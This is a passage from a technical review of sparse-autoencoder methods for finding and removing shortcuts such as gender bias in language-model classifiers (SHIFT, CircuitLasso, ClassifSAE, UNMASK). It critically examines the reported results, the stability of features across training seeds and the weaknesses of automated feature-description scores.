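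People even seem to beat the best case on Pythia's worst group, by 76.0% to 62.9%. This could happen because the best-case control selects features for their effect on gender accuracy, not on the worst group. But the 62.9% is inconsistent with the other two Pythia figures in its row. With equal groups, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% give $u=84.2\%$, which is the average of two groups. If one of them had 62.9%, the other would need 105.5%. The remaining two groups average 92.8%, so neither of them can be as low as 62.9%. At least one of the three figures is probably wrong.

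The neuron control repeats this with single coordinates of the model's vectors. It helps much less on Pythia and makes the results worse on Gemma, because the neurons that matter most for gender also matter for profession. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used human judgement because people could interpret almost none of the neurons. This is good evidence that the autoencoder's directions suit this purpose better than single coordinates do.

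The random control is weaker than it looks. Ablating random features changed almost nothing, which suggests that the researchers drew them from the whole autoencoder, where most features are inactive on any given biography. Ablating a random 55 of the 67 influential features would surely have changed the classifier, and it would show how much the human judgement adds to the search for influential features. The researchers ablated 82% of the influential features for Pythia and 93% for Gemma, so a random choice of the same number would include most of the same ones.

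Marks and colleagues first posted the work in 2024, with results only for Pythia and no random control. In that version, they report that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation. SHIFT, like the method of Wu and colleagues, leaves this part in the model's vectors, so any gender information in it remains available. The results on the balanced data suggest that little of this information mattered here.

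Both versions present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts without knowing in advance what they are. The experiment tests this only partly, because the researchers who inspected the features had also built the dataset around gender and knew what they were likely to find. The case is also unusually clear, with one strong shortcut, two professions and many words that reveal a person's gender. A shortcut such as the style of one hospital's records would be harder to recognise from the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

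### Autoencoders adapted to biographies

SHIFT can only ablate features that the autoencoders have learned. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve SHIFT by training the autoencoders further on relevant data, much as Wu and colleagues do in their second round. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved eight million tokens of similar text from a large general collection and continued training Pythia's autoencoders on it. This raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 12.5%.

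They used the best-case method instead of asking people to judge the features. They tried ablating between 1 and 200 features and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. The gain therefore shows that the adapted autoencoders separate gender from profession better, but it doesn't show whether a person reading the new features would pick the right ones.

### An automated benchmark and its audit

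SHIFT needs features that separate gender from profession, so its success may indicate how good an autoencoder is. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version called *Spurious Correlation Removal*. It trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and ablates the $N$ features most associated with the unwanted attribute. The score measures how much of the bias this removes. Because nobody reads the features, the benchmark tests the autoencoder but not the judgement of which features are relevant.

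In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited this score in three ways.

The first experiment repeated the test on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds. With $N=10$, the average score was 0.174, and the scores of two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. With $N=500$, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over several runs.

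Next, Chanin tracked the score while four autoencoders were trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With $N=500$, the score fell during training, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. With $N=10$, it fell for two of the four.

The third test used artificial data made from 16,384 known features, which let Chanin measure how closely each autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. Across 35 trained autoencoders, the rank correlation between the benchmark score and this match was +0.65 with $N=10$, −0.15 with $N=100$ and −0.64 with $N=500$. Even with $N=10$, a perfect autoencoder built from the true directions and activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On other artificial datasets with a similar design, the correlation with $N=10$ ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Chanin advises against using the benchmark.

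The correlations may be negative because a perfect autoencoder would represent the unwanted attribute with a single feature. Ablating the 500 features most associated with the attribute would then remove that feature and 499 others, some of which the probe needs. A poor autoencoder would spread the attribute over many features, so ablating 500 of them would help more.

Ablation can remove a bias even if the features are mixtures of concepts, so successful removal is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real concepts. The audit weakens that inference from the biography results, but it doesn't undermine the results themselves, which measure the classifier's errors directly.

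### A cheaper search on three models

SHIFT's search for influential features takes several passes through the language model for each text. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace it with a regression, in a method called CircuitLasso. They average each feature's activation over the tokens of a biography, using the autoencoder for a single layer, and fit a linear classifier to the averages $z$:

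$$\min_{A}\; L_{\text{pred}}(y,\,A\cdot z)+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

The penalty sets most of the weights in $A$ to nearly zero. People then inspect the features with the largest weights, pick out those related to gender and set them to zero.

SHIFT corrects a classifier that reads the model's own vectors, whereas CircuitLasso builds a new probe that reads features, so their experiments are about different classifiers. In a linear feature probe, the weights show exactly how much the probe relies on each feature, because ablating feature $c$ lowers the score by $A_c z_c$. But the weights describe only the new probe, and Yin and colleagues warn against reading their weights as causal effects inside the language model.

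They repeated the biography experiment on Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each cell gives the percentages for these three models, in that order:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 / 69.6 / 70.8 | 87.4 / 79.5 / 78.2 | 24.4 / 4.1 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 90.1 / 94.7 | 60.1 / 50.2 / 50.0 | 67.7 / 86.8 / 91.5 |
| Sparse linear probe | 84.0 / 90.5 / 95.0 | 58.0 / 51.5 / 50.5 | 70.0 / 87.5 / 91.0 |
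| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 / 94.2 / 96.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 / 51.3 | 89.0 / 92.4 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 94.2 / 95.1 / 96.9 | 50.6 / 52.8 / 50.5 | 88.7 / 92.9 / 91.5 |

CircuitLasso does about as well as SHIFT, and Yin and colleagues mainly claim that it is faster. On Gemma-2-9B, finding and removing the features took 107 seconds with CircuitLasso and 908 seconds with SHIFT. These times exclude human inspection, which probably takes much longer than either. CircuitLasso selected 59 features on that model and SHIFT selected 71, so it saves only a modest amount of inspection time.

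The simpler methods deserve more attention than they get. The concept bottleneck classifies a biography by its similarity to a list of concept vectors. On Gemma-2-9B, it matches CircuitLasso on the worst group and is 2.2 points behind on profession. The sparse linear probe is nearly as good. Yin and colleagues say they trained this probe "with zero ablation to eliminate the irrelevant features", which could mean that they ablated nothing or set the irrelevant features to zero. If they ablated nothing, most of the improvement on the largest model comes from using sparse features and doesn't require anyone to judge what the features mean.

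The table also shows how unstable the worst-group figure is. For the uncorrected classifier on Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues report 4.1%, while Marks and colleagues report 18.2%. The Pythia figures for SHIFT are identical in both papers, so Yin and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the experiment.

Yin and colleagues describe the gender column as a measure of how easily gender can be predicted from the representation. The numbers fit the earlier definition better, in which the column compares the classifier's own outputs with the gender labels. Under that definition $P+G=s+\tfrac12$, so the two scores can't total more than 150%. For the three uncorrected classifiers, the totals are 149.3%, 149.1% and 149.0%. A gender score near 50% therefore means that the classifier's outputs don't follow gender on average, though gender may still be present in the representation.

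### Features trained to copy the model's decisions

Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, trains an autoencoder for the specific classifier being explained, whereas SHIFT and CircuitLasso use general autoencoders trained without any information about the classifier. ClassifSAE starts with a language model that already performs the classification task and records its internal vector $h$ and predicted label for each text. The autoencoder learns to rebuild $h$, while a small classifier learns to predict the model's label from a limited subset of the autoencoder's features. Training the two together pushes the information behind the model's decisions into that subset.

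The target is the label the model assigned, even when it is wrong, because the aim is to explain the model's decisions. A third term in the loss penalises features that are active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch. Without it, some features were active on a very large share of texts and rose and fell together, which made them hard to tell apart.

The small classifier plays no part in the evaluation. Le Bail and colleagues put the reconstruction $\hat h$ back into the original model and run its remaining layers, $f$. This avoids the problem that a new probe might reach the same labels in a different way. *Recovery accuracy* is the share of texts for which the model's label stays the same after the replacement:

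$$\mathrm{RAcc}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max f(h_i)=\arg\max f(\hat h_i)\big]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the bracketed statement is true and zero otherwise. Low recovery accuracy would mean that the features miss something the model uses, so an explanation based on them would be incomplete.

The *ablation effect* of feature $j$ is the share of texts whose label flips without the feature. If $\hat h_i^{(-j)}$ is the reconstruction of text $i$ without feature $j$, and $S_j$ is the set of texts on which the feature is active, the average over active texts is

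$$\Delta_j^{\text{active}}=\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max f(\hat h_i)\neq\arg\max f(\hat h_i^{(-j)})\big]$$

Zeroing a feature that is already zero has no effect, so the average effect over all texts is $\Delta_j^{\text{active}}$ times the share of texts on which the feature is active. The average over active texts is useful for finding rare shortcuts, and the average over all texts is useful for estimating how many decisions depend on the feature.

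Readability is harder to measure. Le Bail and colleagues encoded every text with a separate sentence model and calculated the similarity among the texts that activate each feature. They compared their method with four others on seven language models and four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Each method extracted 20 concepts. The most important comparison is with HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to have a large effect on the model's output.

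| Method | Model | Recovery accuracy | Labels changed, active texts | Similarity of active texts | Share of texts active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | BERT | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Ordinary Top-K autoencoder | BERT | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | BERT | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |
| HI-Concept | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61% |
| Ordinary Top-K autoencoder | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 42% |
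| ClassifSAE | Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10% |

On BERT, an older and much smaller language model, HI-Concept's features change the label three times as often as ClassifSAE's, but the texts that activate them have much less in common. This trade-off appears on six of the seven models. On the seventh, Llama, ClassifSAE does better on both measures.

This comparison depends on which texts are averaged over. On Llama, multiplying ClassifSAE's 17.6% by its activity rate gives an effect of roughly 2% over all texts. The same calculation gives 4% to 5% for HI-Concept, so its typical feature probably affects more decisions in total.

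The similarity score rewards features whose texts share a topic, so it can be low for features that are useful for finding shortcuts. For example, a feature that responds to texts ending in a full stop would be easy to describe, and it would expose the shortcut that Kantamneni and colleagues found in the texts written by ChatGPT. But it would get a low score, because texts ending in a full stop can be about anything. An auditor who kept only the most "interpretable" features by this measure could discard the ones that reveal how the data were collected.

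Le Bail and colleagues also didn't plant a shortcut. Their ablations show that the model relies on the extracted features, but nobody knows which shortcuts it had learned, so the experiment can't show how many of them an auditor would find.

### Editing the text

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, tests suspected shortcuts without using internal features. Each shortcut is written as a rule that a program can check in the text, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". GPT-4o then rewrites texts so that the rule no longer holds, and the researchers observe how the classifier's output changes.

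A language model proposes the rules after reading examples without their labels. It proposed 625 for MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty rules and duplicates, which left 172, and ran each one on 5,000 examples. They kept rules that correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selected the ten best. The *odds ratio* measures the strength of a correlation. For example, negation words appear in 32% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs, so the odds are 0.32/0.68 and about 0.14/0.86, and their ratio is just under 3.

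The next experiment tests whether the classifier relies on the feature. Suppose the first sentence is "She stayed until the end" and the second is "She did not stay". The second could become "She left early", which removes the negation but is still a contradiction. A classifier that relies on "not" should become less confident in its answer, while one that understands the sentences should give nearly the same answer. An edit counts only if running the rule as a program shows that it no longer holds, and a check with a second language model, Qwen3-32B, indicates that the correct label is unchanged.

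For a rule associated with label $k$, the effect is the average change in the classifier's probability for that label, where $x'_j$ is the edited version of text $x_j$:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(k\mid x'_j)-p(k\mid x_j)\big]$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a rule as confirmed if the edits lower the probability by more than a small threshold and the change is statistically significant. They confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more thorough training. The table gives a selection of the rules, with shifts that appear to be for BERT.

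| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Shift in percentage points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
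| "Is" or "there" in the first sentence, "no" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always" in the first sentence, "never" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT and RoBERTa provide the best evidence here that a model doesn't necessarily rely on every correlation in its training data. Both learned from the same data, so every odds ratio is the same for both, but BERT relies on three rules that RoBERTa seems not to use.

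Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point with the last rule, which has the highest odds ratio and fails on both models, but this example is less convincing. Its listed shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts for some confirmed rules, so it must have failed because the shift was not statistically significant. The rule applies to only about 20 of the 5,000 examples. BERT may well rely on it, and the test may have had too few texts to detect this.

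Faulty edits could also produce some of the smaller effects. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six turned contradictions into something else, a perfect classifier would lower its probability for "contradiction" on those six, and the average shift could reach −6 points even though the classifier used no shortcut. This is less worrying because edits of the same kind produced shifts below 3 points in RoBERTa on the three rules it seems to ignore.

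None of the sentiment rules passed. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on two sets of film reviews with rules such as "contains 'superb', 'excellent' or 'wonderful'". The rules' odds ratios averaged about 5. Thirteen of the 20 rules had enough examples to test, and the average shifts were −0.3 and −0.7 points. They expected this result because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

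The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on the particular sentiment words that were removed, as one would hope. BERT may still use other sentiment words, because each edit has to keep the review positive, so when GPT-4o removes "excellent" it has to express the praise in other words. The result also comes from a single training run on a single model.

The results for toxic comments show that a classifier's reliance on a feature isn't enough to establish that the feature is a shortcut. All ten rules passed on both models. Removing racial or religious terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points on BERT, which looks like a serious fault, since mentioning Muslims doesn't make a comment toxic. But removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, a drop of 67 points, and a toxicity classifier should presumably respond to insults. UNMASK lists both kinds of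 rule together, so someone still has to separate them.

These effects also overlap. When several rules apply to a comment, GPT-4o removes all their patterns at once, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, the rule about interjections no longer passed on BERT.

The confirmed rules can also help correct a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the training comments into groups, such as toxic comments with and without religious terms, and retrained BERT's final layer on equal numbers from each. Accuracy on the worst combination of label and demographic group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Erasing the confirmed features from the internal vectors with LEACE raised this accuracy only to 65.4%, and on MNLI the same approach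 lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

### What an edit and an ablation can each test

Editing a pattern out of the text tests the whole path from the text to the label. It doesn't matter whether the model represents the pattern as one direction, as a circle or in the part that an autoencoder fails to rebuild. An ablation removes only what one feature captures, so if it has no effect, the classifier may not use the concept, or it may get the same information from another feature.

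For a linear probe like the one Wu and colleagues train, an ablation at the probe's own layer reveals even less. It only moves the probe's input along the feature's direction, and the penalty already discourages weights that respond to that change. The ablation would therefore seem to succeed almost by construction, even if the probe used a proxy for the same concept. Replacing "she" with "he" in the text would be a fairer test, because the language model would process the new text from the start, so every coordinate of the representation could change.

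Edited texts are also more realistic than ablations. Ablating 43 features in Gemma creates internal vectors that perhaps no real text would produce. This may partly explain why profession accuracy was only 76% until Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the rules behind their edits can't express topic, style or other properties that depend on meaning. Even when a rule can express a property, an edit can't hold everything else constant. For example, GPT-4o may have to rewrite most of a sentence so that it shares no more than two words with another, and the classifier may be reacting to the rewriting rather than to the change in overlap. Comparing the result with equally extensive rewrites that leave the rule true would help to separate the two effects.

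An ablation leaves the text unchanged, so it can test features that nobody knows how to edit. For example, a biography may suggest that its subject is a woman through dozens of small cues that a simple rule would miss. If the model combines these cues into one internal feature, researchers can switch that feature off for every biography. They can also leave it off after the test to correct the classifier, which is usually more practical than editing every text the classifier receives.

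To check SHIFT's ablation, a researcher could swap the gendered words in the test biographies and see whether the classifier's answers still change. If they do, the classifier is still getting information about gender through something other than the ablated features. The biographies would also be useful for comparing Wu and colleagues' penalty with its random-feature control, because the balanced test set would directly measure how much each version relies on gender.

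## Tests of the features and their descriptions

SHIFT and the penalty of Wu and colleagues both depend on a list of features that a person or a language model has judged irrelevant. The list is useful only if the features are stable properties of the language model, rather than accidents of one autoencoder's training, and their descriptions match what they respond to. A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Kantamneni and colleagues' feature for places in Italy worked very well even though its description was about researchers' names. An autoencoder can also learn a feature that is accurately described but that a second autoencoder would lack.

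### Training the same autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, set by a number called the *seed*. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seed matters. They trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small and fairly old language model. Each had 16,384 features and kept 64 active per token. All 96 were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

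A feature reappears in another run if that run has a direction whose cosine similarity with the feature is at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 52% | 10% |
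| Tokens on which the average feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Well-scored descriptions containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Well-scored descriptions containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Longer training helps only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Suppose two auditors train autoencoders like these with different seeds, and the first lists 10,000 unintended features. If the listed features are typical, about 2,500 of them have no close match in the second auditor's autoencoder. The second auditor can't confirm or dispute a claim that the classifier relies on one of those unmatched features.

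This instability may matter less for a classifier than one would expect from that number. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable features, using four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than switching off the stable ones.

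But predicting the next token is a different task from spotting a shortcut. Many unstable features respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation, and shortcuts often involve these too. In Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset, for example, a full stop distinguished ChatGPT's texts. The features most useful for finding such shortcuts could be among the least reproducible.

### Subspaces and pooled features

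Gerasimov and colleagues argue that instability often arises because autoencoders divide up the same region of the latent space differently. On the circle for the days of the week, for example, one autoencoder might place its directions at Monday and Thursday, while another might place them halfway between days. Both would cover the same plane, but few of their features would match.

They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. The features learned for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they covered a similar region in each run.

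An auditor could therefore work with subspaces instead of single features. This would work for the days of the week, because a developer could forbid the classifier to use the whole plane. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features together span a region with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the 768 coordinates. No short description could cover a region that large, and forbidding it would remove more than half of the space. The approach needs a way to divide the region into small parts that people can name, which Gerasimov and colleagues leave to future work.

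A more practical remedy is to pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new autoencoder from the ones that reappear most often. After brief training, the new autoencoder reconstructed GPT-2's vectors about as well as an ordinary one, and its average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. An auditor has to train several autoencoders to do this, and choosing features by how often they reappear leaves out many of the features that respond to spelling.

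The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. The older type, which penalises activations instead of keeping the top $K$, had less than 1% unstable features but explained only 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main Top-K version. Within the Top-K type, the unstable share rose from 5% at $K=32$ to 12% at $K=80$. Wu and colleagues' choice of $K=20$ should therefore help, but they don't report training their autoencoder with a second seed. A developer could easily test their method by repeating all six steps with a new seed and counting how many test messages change label.

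### The most influential features can be the least stable

A test that switches off random sets of features can miss a small group with unusually large effects. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In seven of the ten models they tested, the top 50 were less reproducible than the average feature.

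The cause is *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. In the middle layers of these models, they concentrate 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction in many ways.

For example, suppose the vector to rebuild is $(10,0,0)$. One autoencoder might use the directions $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and $(0.8,\,-0.6,\,0)$, each with an activation of 6.25. After scaling, their first coordinates add up to 10 and their second coordinates cancel. Another autoencoder might use $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$ and $(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$ with the same activations. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the cosine between any direction in the first pair and any direction in the second is 0.64, so no feature counts as reappearing.

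Setting the first feature to zero leaves $(5,\,-3.75,\,0)$. Half of the large value is missing, and the second coordinate now has an error that the first feature used to cancel. Delisle and Tan tested which of these effects matters more by removing only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the whole feature. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from breaking the cancellation, and an auditor would be mistaken to treat it as evidence of an important concept.

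This result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more, although the two seem to conflict. The features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the total. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

The problem matters for SHIFT because SHIFT selects features by their effect on a classifier. Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in their biography experiment, and neither is among the seven affected models. The problem would be a greater concern for an auditor who applied SHIFT to GPT-2 or Qwen-2.5-7B.

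A dominant direction can also hide reconstruction errors. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly, then

$$\text{total error}=(1-w)\times\text{error on everything else}$$

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that their Mistral-7B vectors are not an extreme case, although Mistral-7B is not one of the ten models. Before the second round of training, the error on the toxicity data was 0.45. If the autoencoder rebuilt any dominant direction well and did no worse than guessing the average on the rest, the formula limits $w$ to at most 0.55. This limit is plausible because Wu and colleagues use only the last token, which leaves out the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out that position cuts the dominant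 direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so a developer should measure it for each model.

Delisle and Tan propose two fixes. The first removes the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The second works on an existing autoencoder and leaves any feature noticeably aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking. It excluded at most 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the top 50 reappeared.

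Neither repair makes the whole autoencoder reproducible. The share of all features that reappeared in another run stayed between 44% and 68%. The repairs would help two auditors agree on the most influential features, but not on the full list of tens of thousands.

### Different words, different features

Two audits with the same autoencoder can disagree if their texts are worded differently. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. The study used Top-K autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 and grouped features by how often they are active.

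Common features, active at least half the time, nearly always survived. Rare features, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, survived much less often, and the main reason was the number of features kept per input, $K$. Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but reduced the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%. The total number of features made little difference.

With a large $K$, many features near the Top-K cutoff have almost equal scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. The active features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders to keep a text's active features ranked above their nearest competitors when the text was paraphrased. This raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

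Some of these disappearances are correct. A feature for the word "According" should switch off when a paraphrase replaces the word, but a feature for requests to find someone's home should stay on when the request is paraphrased.

Wu and colleagues' low $K$ also helps here. But their average feature is active on about 0.03% of texts, far below the 0.5% at which Huang and colleagues' rare group begins, so the survival rates may not apply to their features. The penalty doesn't depend on which features are active, so paraphrasing a message would affect the explanation of its label more than the penalty.

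### Features with the right direction that never activate

Even a feature that reappears in every run may fail to detect the concept it seems to match. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small artificial model that represented 22 known concepts in eight coordinates. Bal trained autoencoders on the model's vectors and looked for a feature matching each concept's direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching features never activated when their concept was present, compared with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained one. Some of these inactive features had a cosine of almost exactly 1 with their concept.

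One cause is that other features may push a feature with the right direction out of the top $K$. This mainly affects poorly trained autoencoders.

Another cause is superposition, in which a model can represent two concepts that rarely occur together as opposite directions on a single line. Suppose toxic intent is $(1,0)$ and cooking is $(-1,0)$, and the autoencoder learns only $(-1,0)$. If we ignore the sign, this feature matches both concepts perfectly. But its dot product with a toxic message's representation is negative, so its activation is zero.

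Such a feature would mislead an auditor who uses ablation. Setting it to zero on a toxic message changes nothing, which suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on toxic intent even if it does.

A feature whose direction has cooking at one end and toxic intent at the other would cause a problem for Wu and colleagues' penalty. If only texts about cooking activate the feature, GPT-4o-mini would describe it correctly and rate it irrelevant. The penalty uses the absolute value of the classifier's overlap with the direction, so it would discourage the classifier from using either end, including toxic intent.

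There is still little evidence from real language models. Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 and found matches for only seven, and one of the matching features never activated when its concept was present. A few features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that searching for the nearest direction is an unreliable way to locate a concept.

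### How descriptions are scored, and why random features pass

Researchers usually score a description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. One language model writes the description from texts that activate the feature. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. The *detection score* is the share of correct predictions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a high score shows that an autoencoder has learned anything. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions they had partly randomised:

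- The decoder's directions stay fixed at random values.
- The directions can move during training but have to stay near their random starting points.
- The encoder stays fixed at random values, so each feature's activity follows a random pattern.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each version, using up to 15 texts per feature. Each description was then tested on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. The average score was 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for the version with near-random directions. Features from the randomised versions had sensible descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

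Other common tests also showed little difference between them. When a probe had to recognise a concept from a single feature, the version with fixed random directions and the ordinary autoencoder both scored 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

The comparison is less damning for sparse autoencoders than the averages suggest. The version that closely matches the ordinary autoencoder still learns, within limits. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, while the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and explicitly not as a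 verdict against sparse autoencoders.

The experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. An auditor who checked every feature of such an autoencoder would still miss most of the concepts in the data.

Retraining an autoencoder with another seed can detect some problems that the detection score misses. Random directions in a space with thousands of coordinates are almost perpendicular, so two autoencoders with different random directions would share hardly any features. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar when they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, though many features still had high detection scores.

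A randomised autoencoder would also make a good control for Wu and colleagues' method. A developer could describe and rate its features in the usual way, then train a classifier with the resulting penalty. If the F1 score on toxicity stayed at about 50%, the learned directions would have contributed little.

### Why the scores are flattering

A balanced test makes a description look more precise than it is. The average feature in Wu and colleagues' autoencoder is active on about one text in 3,277. If its description lets a judge recognise 95% of the texts that activate it and reject 95% of the others, the detection score on a balanced test is 0.95. But in a million ordinary texts, the judge would pick out about 290 correctly and 50,000 wrongly. Fewer than 1% of the texts it picked out would activate the feature.

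The choice of test texts can also make a score hard to interpret. According to their appendix, Gerasimov and colleagues tested each description on 12 texts chosen for their activations and two random ones. If all 12 activate the feature, a judge who always answers yes scores 86%, higher than the average for their ordinary autoencoder. The paper may have swapped two of the counts, but the example shows why a score needs to be reported alongside the score that guessing would get.

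Random texts are also easy to reject. Most have nothing to do with repairs or theft, so a vague description works as well as an exact one. Texts that are close to the description but don't activate the feature are a harder test.

Another reason the texts that activate a feature most strongly make descriptions look better than they are is that they show only the top of the feature's range, where its meaning tends to be clearest. Texts that activate it more weakly may have little in common with them. A description based on the strongest activations also covers when a feature is active but not what it does, a criticism that *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes of the whole approach.

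Wu and colleagues' check is weaker than a detection score because GPT-4o-mini checks each summary against the same ten spans the summary was based on, and they report no test on new texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a description as weak if it consists only of selected activating texts, and as moderate if the description correctly predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts. Stronger evidence requires difficult negative examples and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

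### One description for many features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined how often different features share a description, using 722 features from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that people had labelled for Marks and colleagues' work. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

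McCann measures the ambiguity with entropy. If $N_a$ features have label $a$, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a feature's label is

$$H=\sum_a \frac{N_a}{722}\log_2 N_a=2.85\ \text{bits}$$

This is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. A detection score can't reveal the problem, because a description that fits several features can predict each of them well.

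The figures probably overstate how often an auditor would have this problem. The most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the collection covers a narrow set of topics. It also combines features from two models and many layers, whereas an auditor would normally know which layer a feature came from.

A shared label is a problem only when it omits a difference that matters. If all 101 features respond to plural nouns and nothing else, a toxicity classifier can ignore them all. The people who labelled these features, however, noted that some were active in algebra and others in scientific texts. Those features might be useful in a classifier that sorts documents by subject, but a rating based on the label "plural nouns" would penalise them.

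### The fingernail feature

The Crazy Glue feature in Wu and colleagues' toxicity task shows how a wrong description can pass every check. GPT-4o-mini's summary, about fixing or repairing items, seems to rest on ten spans, but these contain only three different texts:

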